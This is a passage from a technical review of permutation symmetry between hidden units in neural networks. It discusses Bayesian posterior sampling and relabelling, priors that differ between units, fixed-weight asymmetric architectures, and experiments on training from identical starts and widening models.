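The heavy scheme with nonzero constants reduced the error by a third. Rochussen attributes this to symmetry breaking, because fixing weights at random positions helped less. But random positions also give each unit its own set of fixed weights, so this control breaks the permutation symmetry too. It achieved about half of the heavy scheme's improvement and most of the light scheme's. The light scheme with zeros removes the symmetry in principle, yet made the results slightly worse. The experiment shows that fixing weights at nonzero values helps a factorised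 fit, but it does not separate the effect of the symmetry from other effects of having fewer uncertain weights.

The method also needs narrow neighbouring layers. A layer of width $D_l$ between layers of widths $D_{l-1}$ and $D_{l+1}$ keeps

$$\max(0,\;D_l-D_{l-1}-D_{l+1}+2)$$

units without any fixed weight, and at most one is allowed. Two hidden layers of 50 units satisfy this condition. A single hidden layer of 50 units with eight inputs and one output would leave 43 units interchangeable.

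In 2017 Pourzanjani and co-workers proposed an ordering constraint that requires each unit's bias to be larger than that of the unit before it. Exactly one of the $M!$ copies of a network satisfies the constraint, so under an exchangeable prior it leaves exact Bayesian predictions unchanged, unlike fixing weights. The constraint works less well when two biases are nearly equal. If they are 0.10 and 0.12, swapping all the other weights of the two units gives almost the same function, and both arrangements satisfy the constraint. Kurle and co-workers raised this objection in 2021 and proposed adding connections with fixed weights that bypass a layer.

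### Sampling first and relabelling afterwards

The symmetry does not harm exact Bayesian prediction, because every permuted copy of the weights gives the same output. Wiese and colleagues argue that the symmetry is benign. For activation functions with finitely many symmetries, such as tanh, they divide the weight space into regions that are relabelled or sign-flipped versions of one reference region, and prove that the reference region alone gives the full predictive distribution.

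Markov chain sampling draws a sequence of networks from the posterior by making small random moves. A chain doesn't need to visit every copy of a network made by permuting its hidden units, because the copies all compute the same function. Wiese and colleagues therefore recommend running many short chains in parallel, each of which can find a functionally different solution, and derive an upper bound on the number of chains needed. In their experiments, the parallel chains predicted better than a single long chain or local approximations. They relabel the hidden units in the samples afterwards only to make the posterior easier to interpret.

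Relabelling hidden units is essential for summarising the samples weight by weight. Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024), in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST and drew 1,000 posterior samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They replaced the samples with a factorised Gaussian with the same means and variances, once directly and once after relabelling each sample to match a reference network as closely as possible. They did the same for an ensemble of five independently trained networks.

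| Test accuracy (%) | Original networks | Factorised summary, direct | Factorised summary, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.43 | 11.11 | 82.34 |
| Ensemble of five | 98.66 | 52.25 | 97.72 |

Without relabelling, the summary of the Monte Carlo samples is barely better than guessing among ten digits. Relabelling recovers nearly all the accuracy for the ensemble, but the Monte Carlo summary still loses 16 percentage points, so permutations do not fully explain why the factorised summary fails there. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the matching algorithm works less well on networks with different loss levels. Another possibility is that the posterior is not close to a single factorised Gaussian even after relabelling.

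In the same paper, Xiao and colleagues directly tested the rule that permuting a network's hidden units before training permutes the trained network in the same way. They trained a network and several copies whose hidden units they had permuted beforehand, with a different random order of batches. After training, they searched for the permutation that best matched each copy to the original. This permutation required almost exactly as many pairwise swaps as the one they had applied at the start, over the whole range from 0 to 511, so the units had kept the identities that their initial weights gave them.

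Alignment also changes how two variational fits compare. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, started two fits from different random points and moved gradually from one to the other, interpolating the means and the standard deviations. Halfway along, predictions were poor, since the interpolation blends units that have nothing to do with each other. They then looked for the permutation matrix $P$ that minimises

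$$\lVert m_0-Pm_1\rVert^2+\lVert s_0-Ps_1\rVert^2,$$

where $m_0,m_1$ are the means and $s_0,s_1$ the standard deviations of the two fits. For a single vector an algorithm can solve this matching problem exactly in polynomial time. In a multilayer network each hidden layer's permutation affects two weight matrices, and the solution is only approximate.

After the hidden units of two variational solutions were aligned, the loss along the path between them hardly rose, across several architectures and datasets. Rossi and colleagues conjecture that variational solutions are generally connected in this way once their units are aligned. If so, the two solutions differed mainly in which unit had learned which feature. This evidence covers only variational solutions, and the exact posterior may contain solutions that this method never reaches.

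### What the sampled posterior of a wide network looks like

The variational results do not show whether wide networks have uninformative posteriors or whether the approximation alone is at fault. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* by drawing up to 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 chains for a single network.

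In networks with many more units than the task requires, the distribution of a single weight looked much like its prior, centred on zero, as it does in a factorised fit that has collapsed. But the sampled weights were still correlated in intricate ways, the networks predicted well, and Kobialka and colleagues found no sign that the data were being ignored. The information lay in the dependence between weights, which a factorised distribution discards.

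A linear example shows how this can happen. In a network with one input and $M$ linear units, the output is $\beta x$ with $\beta=\sum_j w_jv_j$. If the data determine $\beta$ exactly, then under a zero-mean Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, each weight's posterior still has mean zero and variance close to $\tau^2$. The covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights is only $\beta/M$, which is 0.01 with 100 units and $\beta=1$. Any one unit therefore reveals almost nothing about $\beta$, even though the sum over units is known exactly.

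For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Kobialka and colleagues analyse the networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights. If such a network has spare units, several units can together replace one necessary unit by pointing in the same direction, and their lengths can differ. Near these solutions, the units' shares of the total squared length follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With 13 inputs and two units in the group, each typically has between 37% and 63% of the total. Units in one group therefore have overlap 1 with each other and similar lengths even when the learning algorithm works correctly. The prior favours neither specialisation within the group nor a single dominant unit. This result holds only near the smallest-weight solutions, where much of the posterior is assumed to lie.

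The number of relabelled copies of each solution did not make sampling impractical. For a fully connected network on the Airfoil regression data and a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the predictive density stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains. This agrees with Wiese and colleagues' argument that a sampler needs to find functionally different solutions and can ignore the copies.

### Priors that differ between units

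An unequal prior changes the posterior itself. When the copies are well separated, a fit to one copy incurs a penalty of $-\ln\pi$, where $\pi$ is that copy's share of the posterior probability. Under an exchangeable prior every share is $1/M!$, so the penalty is $\ln M!$. In the two-unit example with prior variances 1 and 4, the better arrangement had 6.5 times the density of the other, so the penalty for fitting it is about 0.14 nats instead of 0.69.

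The amount of permutation symmetry depends on which units have equal priors. Wei and Sun (2026) prove this in *PDGMM-VAE* for a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that encodes each data point in a few latent variables and reconstructs it from them. They give each latent variable its own prior, a mixture of Gaussians. Permuting latent variables with equal priors leaves the training objective unchanged, but other permutations do not, so there is no permutation symmetry if all the priors are different. The proof assumes that the two networks can compensate for a reordering of the latent variables.

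The argument for latent variables also applies to weights. Reordering hidden units never changes the likelihood, so it leaves the posterior unchanged exactly when it leaves the prior unchanged. If 100 units are split into ten groups of ten, with a different prior for each group, $(10!)^{10}$ permutations still leave the posterior unchanged. The penalty due to symmetry falls from $\ln 100!$, or 364 nats, to at most 151 nats plus the penalty for choosing among the groupings, which the priors make unequally probable.

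Wei and Sun train the priors together with the networks, which weakens the guarantee because the theorem holds for fixed priors. If the priors are adjustable, permuting the latent variables and their priors together leaves the objective unchanged, whatever the priors' values. A learner that started all the priors with the same parameters and all the latent variables in the same state would keep them alike. Something must still make them differ at the start, as the random prior means do in Lucibello and colleagues' message passing.

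Differences in variance are also a poor way to tell some units apart. For two units with prior variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the log-ratio of the densities of the two arrangements is

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert w_1\rVert^2-\lVert w_2\rVert^2\big)\Big(\frac1{\sigma_2^2}-\frac1{\sigma_1^2}\Big).$$

If two hidden units have zero-mean Gaussian priors with different variances, the log-ratio of the prior densities before and after swapping their weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ is zero when the vectors have equal length, whatever their directions. If the priors instead have different means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and a common variance $\sigma^2$, the log-ratio is $(w_1-w_2)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)/\sigma^2$, which is zero only when the two differences are orthogonal. With 784 inputs and prior means drawn with standard deviation $\sigma/10$, the log-ratio for two typical weight vectors has a standard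 deviation of 5.6 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 270 to 1.

Kobialka and colleagues advocate the isotropic Gaussian, arguing that if only the function matters, a prior that respects the network's symmetries is the principled baseline. However, a prior that treats units unequally gives the same distribution over functions as its average over all relabellings, which is exchangeable. Prior variances of 1 and 4 amount to the belief that one of the two features is probably weaker than the other, without specifying which unit carries it. The unequal prior distorts the posterior only through this added belief, which is harmless if the features do differ in strength and misleading if they are all equally strong.

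The distortion fades with more data, as the examples outweigh the prior in determining which function is correct, but the symmetry stays broken. With few examples, the distortion can be noticeable. For a unit with 784 inputs, shifting each weight's mean by a tenth of a standard deviation moves the unit's prior by 3.9 nats in total, slightly more than the 3 nats per unit lost to the symmetry in a layer of 50 units. Rochussen lists as an open question whether fixing weights harms the true posterior, and fixed weights restrict the network more than shifted means do.

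## Experiments with gradient training: identical starts and built-in differences between units

Gradient training normally starts from random weights, so the hidden units already differ before the first update. Some experiments remove these initial differences and look for what else can make the units differ. Others keep the random start and add permanent differences between units.

### Networks that start with identical features

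Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, began with one hidden layer of ReLU units trained on MNIST. They drew a few distinct rows of incoming weights and copied them until the layer was full. The outgoing weights were random as usual, so the copies could become different during training. Test error still rose as the number of distinct rows fell, and some results suggested that adding copies was worse than adding no units. Adding a little independent noise to each copy largely removed the harm.

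The gradient formula suggests a reason. With ten classes, each unit has ten outgoing weights, and the first update to its incoming weights is a combination of ten vectors that are the same for every copy of the unit. The first update can therefore separate the copies in at most ten directions, whereas independent noise separates them in all 784.

Their main experiment also removed the differences between outgoing weights. It used ConstNet, a convolutional network with about 17 million weights. The network's units are channels, each of which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The first layer is initialised to average the three colour channels, so its output channels are identical copies. Every later convolution and the output layer start at zero, and skip connections carry the signal past the convolutions. The image still reaches the output layer, so the network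 can learn from this state, but all the channels in a layer are interchangeable.

After 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, ConstNet reached a test accuracy of 95.37% when its channels started out identical and 95.40% when it started from random weights. A standard network of similar design reached 95.77%. No noise was added deliberately, but the identical channels became different because of rounding on the graphics processor (GPU). The GPU splits long additions among parallel threads and rounds every partial sum, so the total depends slightly on the order of the terms, which varies from run to run. Two identical channels can then receive gradients that differ in their last digits. When Blumenfeld and colleagues forced the GPU to compute deterministically, accuracy fell to 24.79%.

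The invariance proof predicts this failure. With identical channels, each three-by-three convolution has only nine distinct weights, so the 17 million weights amount to a few hundred numbers. Ziyin and colleagues state more generally that a network in a symmetric state learns exactly as some smaller model does. Accuracy is above the 10% expected from random guessing because even a single feature can sort images into a few ranges of its value.

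Dropout can only partly replace the rounding noise. The main dropout result, 95.46% accuracy with 1% of units dropped, came from runs that also used the default non-deterministic arithmetic. Shorter runs of 200 epochs separate the two sources of noise. The table gives the percentage test accuracy for ConstNet with identical channels.

| GPU and number format | Neither | Rounding noise only | 1% dropout only | Both |
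|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080, 32-bit | 24.96 | 94.09 | 92.99 | 94.80 |
| RTX 2080, 32-bit | 24.80 | 77.81 | 92.58 | 94.82 |
| RTX 2080, 16-bit | 22.55 | 38.61 | 92.55 | 94.62 |

Dropout alone worked reliably but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Blumenfeld and colleagues attribute the loss to the first convolution, where dropout is not normally applied. Applying dropout in every layer closed the gap. Rounding noise alone was unreliable. On the older GPU, a third of the runs took too many epochs to break the symmetry, and on the newer one more than half ended below 80% accuracy. In 16-bit arithmetic the noise was too weak, possibly because a coarse format can round small differences away even though its rounding errors are larger.

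The long and variable delays fit the plateau calculations, in which the escape time depends on the logarithm of the initial difference. A 32-bit floating-point number has a relative rounding error of about $6\times10^{-8}$. If differences grow exponentially, it takes 14.3 time constants to get from that size to 0.1, compared with 2.3 from a difference of 0.01. Blumenfeld and colleagues conclude that the state with identical features is "extremely unstable" in this network. Once the channels had separated, the average overlap between them converged in almost every layer to about the value for random starts. However, training from the identical start lagged a few epochs behind and failed completely at high learning rates that still worked with random starts.

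Besides instability, training requires differences between channels to spread through the network. To test this, Blumenfeld and colleagues built LeakyNet, which has no skip connections and 13 convolutions that together pass the signal through at the start. A convolution can do this by connecting each channel to its own successor or by averaging all the channels. The two give the same output when the channels are identical, but averaging erases any differences that arose in earlier layers. With no averaging layers, LeakyNet reached 94.05% accuracy, against 95.57% from random weights. Accuracy fell to 87.85% with five averaging layers, 44.89% with seven and 29.77% with 13. Layers that mixed the two patterns trained well as long as the one-to-one part was not zero.

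Rounding noise cannot break the symmetry between units in every learner. In Lucibello and colleagues' message passing with a homogeneous prior, the messages that would move the weights are exactly zero, so summing them in a different order produces no rounding differences. ConstNet avoids this problem because its skip connections carry nonzero values from the start.

*Reevaluating Zero Initialization in Deep Learning* describes methods that let networks learn when all weights and biases start at zero. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, zero initialization matched or beat random initialization in some settings, mainly in fully connected and convolutional networks.

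### Copied units in a language model

Identical units also arise when engineers widen a network partway through training to save computation. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, studied this in a language model with 2.5 billion weights. The model is a mixture of experts, so each piece of text passes through only some of its parallel sub-networks. They trained it on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), doubled the hidden layer of every expert from 512 to 1,024 units, and trained it on 100 billion more.

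One way to widen the layer is to copy every unit and halve the outgoing weights, which leaves the network's function unchanged. This applies Fukumizu and Amari's construction with $s=\tfrac12$ to every unit at once. The copied network still finished with a clearly higher loss than networks whose new weights were random or zero on at least one side. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to identical gradients, which keep each pair of copies the same. The higher loss occurred with both AdamW, a standard optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, and Muon, which computes updates for whole weight matrices.

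Their remedy keeps the copied weights and changes the update rule. It clears the optimiser's running averages of past gradients for the new units only and temporarily raises their learning rate. Swapping an old unit with a new one then changes the update, so the invariance proof no longer applies. The full method saved up to 35% of the training compute when doubling the width, and did better on later evaluations than a wide model trained from scratch. Part of that gain comes from a separate step that keeps the size of the activations constant, not from symmetry breaking.

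### Networks whose units cannot be swapped

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, removed the permutation symmetry from the architecture. Their main method fixes some incoming weights of each unit at random values that training never changes, in a different pattern for each unit, much as Rochussen did in Bayesian networks. A second method replaces the activation function with

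$$\sigma(z)=\eta(Fz)\odot z,$$

where $z$ is the vector of the units' weighted sums, $F$ is a fixed random matrix, $\eta$ is the logistic function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each unit's output then depends on its own fixed mixture of all the sums. Lim and colleagues prove that this function does not commute with any reordering of the units.

They trained pairs of networks from different random starts and averaged each pair's weights. The barrier is the test loss of the averaged network minus the average loss of the two originals. It is high when unit 5 in one network does a different job from unit 5 in the other. For comparison, they aligned ordinary networks with Git Re-Basin, an algorithm that reorders one network's units to match the other's. They tested fully connected networks, ResNets (convolutional networks with skip connections), and a graph network that classifies scientific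 papers, the nodes of a citation graph.

| Network and data | Ordinary | Ordinary, aligned | Asymmetric activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | about 0 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citations | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

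Fixed weights nearly removed the barrier in three of the four cases, but the two networks in each pair shared the same fixed weights, and these were large. In one typical setting they had a standard deviation of 1, compared with about $1/\sqrt{1000}$ for the trainable weights. A single fixed weight then contributes as much variance to a unit's weighted sum as 1,000 trainable weights. With ten fixed weights per unit, unit 5 in one network and unit 5 in the other would have an overlap of about $10/11$ before training. The low barrier shows that the fixed weights determine which unit learns which feature, but it doesn't show that the units specialise better, because the ordinary networks in each pair also worked well on their own.

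The fixed weights also made training slower. An ordinary ResNet took 11 epochs on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most asymmetric versions took up to 72. Across 10,000 small ResNets of each type, average test accuracy was 73.8% for ordinary networks and 64.0% for those with fixed weights. Yet the loss fell steadily along the straight line from initial to final weights in all 300 asymmetric networks tested, compared with 26.3% of ordinary ones.

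Lim and colleagues also tested variational inference. After 50 epochs, fixed weights raised the accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 56.8% to 58.4%, but left it at about 82% on CIFAR-10. A 16-layer fully connected network gained the most, rising from 13.5% to 55.2%. The ordinary 16-layer network had barely learned, while an ordinary eight-layer one reached 56.4%, so the fixed weights may have helped mainly by carrying signals through many layers.

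A further test suggests that some benefits don't come from removing permutations. Lim and colleagues trained other networks to predict a classifier's accuracy from its weights, and the predictions were better for classifiers with fixed weights. This was true even of predictors built to ignore the order of the units, for which the permutation symmetry was never an obstacle. The asymmetric activation function provably removes the permutation symmetry, yet it lowered the barrier less than aligning ordinary networks did.

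### Units that stay interchangeable on the data

This may be because two units with different constraints can still behave alike on the inputs they receive. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, call a unit identifiable if it learns the same feature in independent training runs. Identifiability requires more than specialisation, which requires only that units differ within one run.

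Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, and that one unit has no connection to the left pixel while another has none to the right. The architecture does not allow a swap, but each unit can learn the other's function by reading the pixel it has. Bürgin and colleagues therefore ask how large a unit's trainable weights must become for it to take over another unit's function. Suppose unit $i$ has fixed weights $f_i$ and trainable weights $u_i$, which add up to $a_i=f_i+u_i$. If units 1 and 2 exchange functions, the sum of their squared trainable weights increases by

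$$2\,(a_1-a_2)\cdot(f_1-f_2).$$

Under weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$, this adds $\lambda(a_1-a_2)\cdot(f_1-f_2)$ to the loss, which is exactly the log-ratio for two units whose Gaussian priors have means $f_1$ and $f_2$ and variance $1/\lambda$. Gradient training with added fixed weights is therefore gradient training under an inhomogeneous prior, and fixing a weight outright corresponds to a prior with zero variance. If the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, only the parts of the weights inside it affect the units' outputs, and the fixed weights of two units can be nearly equal there.

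With $M$ units and data of dimension $k$, Bürgin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the distance between the two most similar units' fixed weights that scales as $\sqrt{k}\,M^{-2/k}$. For 64 units this gives 0.02, 1.0 and 4.4 for $k=2$, 8 and 32, up to a constant factor. They tested the prediction with fully connected networks with fixed weights, trained on artificial Gaussian clusters. Averaging two independently trained networks reduced training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points for $k=2$, 15.7 for $k=8$ and 6.1 for $k=32$. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend is large.

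The size of the fixed weights also mattered on real images. In fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, masks that set some weights to zero removed the permutation symmetry in theory. However, averaging two such networks still gave poor results, and aligning their units helped about as much as it does for ordinary networks. Averaging worked without alignment in the fully connected networks when the fixed weights had a standard deviation of 1, and partly worked in the ResNets when the standard deviation was 2.

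Masks that fix some weights at zero can be enough to distinguish hidden units if each input carries separate information. Bürgin and colleagues built inputs with 20 entries from two random numbers $a$ and $b$, each repeated $t$ times, with zeros elsewhere. Each connection was trainable with probability 0.15 and otherwise fixed at zero. With $t=1$, a unit can read $a$ with probability 15%, so many units differ in what they can compute. With $t=10$, the probability is 80%, and most units can compute the same functions. As expected, averaging two networks worked for small $t$ and failed for large $t$.

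Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the trainable parts of a two-layer ReLU network stay small compared with its fixed weights, the network remains close to one with random, untrained features, which cannot approximate some targets well. This may partly explain the slow training that Lim and colleagues observed. An inhomogeneous prior with widely separated means makes it predictable which unit learns which feature, but it also pulls each unit towards a direction chosen before seeing any data.

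### Unequal scales for the units

A prior can also differ between units in its variance. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2023), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, give each unit a fixed scale:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,v_j\,\varphi\!\Big(\frac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big),\qquad \lambda_j=\frac{\gamma}{M}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

The outgoing weights $v_j$ are fixed at 1 or −1 at random, and the incoming weights start as independent standard Gaussians. The $p_j$ decrease as a power of $j$. With $\gamma=1$, all units have the same scale. With $\gamma=0.5$, $p_j\propto j^{-2}$ and 2,000 units, the first unit's scale $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$ is about 0.55, 35 times that of a typical unit.

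For ReLU units, the scale can be moved inside the activation function. This gives an ordinary network in which the incoming weights of unit $j$ start with variance $\lambda_j$ and have a learning rate proportional to $\lambda_j$. Unequal scales are therefore equivalent to an inhomogeneous starting distribution combined with unequal learning rates.

Caron and colleagues prove that a wide enough network reaches zero training error whenever $\gamma>0$, and that it learns features only if $\gamma<1$. Learning features means that the incoming weights, and the kernel that summarises how the network responds to training, still change when the layer is very wide. With equal scales of $1/\sqrt M$, each unit moves less as the layer widens, and the network behaves almost as if its features were fixed.

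The experiments used networks with 2,000 hidden units on simulated data, four small regression datasets, 5,000 MNIST images and CIFAR-10, which was represented by 512 features from a ResNet pretrained on a larger image collection. On the simulated data, equal scales gave the fastest training and changed the features little or not at all. Smaller $\gamma$ and steeper $p_j$ changed the features more, and the trained networks kept more of their performance when the researchers deleted the least important units. A small set of their units also worked better as inputs to a new network.

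These results are weaker evidence of specialisation than the term "feature learning" suggests. A unit can move far from its starting point without becoming different from the others, and Caron and colleagues did not measure overlaps. Deleting units does less harm partly because unequal scales put much of the output into a few units by design. The comparison also depends on the chosen equal scale. If all units instead have the scale $1/M$, the standard alternative, wide networks learn features even though the units are treated alike.

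The experiments also do not show whether unequal scales could separate identical units, because every run began with random weights. Two units with the same incoming weights and the same $v_j$ but different scales would at first move along the same line at different speeds, so their weights would differ but they would not learn separate directions. Starting the trainable weights equal in a network with unequal scales or fixed weights would test whether the built-in difference is enough to separate the units.

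### Chosen weights in fixed positions

Asymmetry can also come from the starting weights alone, with an ordinary architecture. In *Breaking Random-Init Symmetry*, Al Ammiri proposes Theory-Init, which places predetermined rows of incoming weights at fixed positions in the first layer. The middle layers start as the identity matrix plus small Gaussian noise, which roughly preserves each feature's position, and the output layer starts with small random weights.

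Al Ammiri tested this on four regression tasks and with a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two networks trained from different random seeds ended close together in weight space, while pairs with ordinary random starts ended about ten times further apart. Git Re-Basin reordered the units only in the pairs with ordinary random starts.

Much of this follows from sharing a start, since Xiao and colleagues found that units keep the identities their initial weights give them. Two runs that begin with nearly the same rows in the same positions should therefore match, whatever the rows contain. Al Ammiri likewise finds that breaking the symmetry does not depend on which rows are used, although the gain in accuracy does. That gain appeared on physics-related tasks when the rows also encoded theory about the target. Those runs started with information about the features as well as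 an order for the units, so their higher accuracy is not evidence that a homogeneous random start prevents specialisation.
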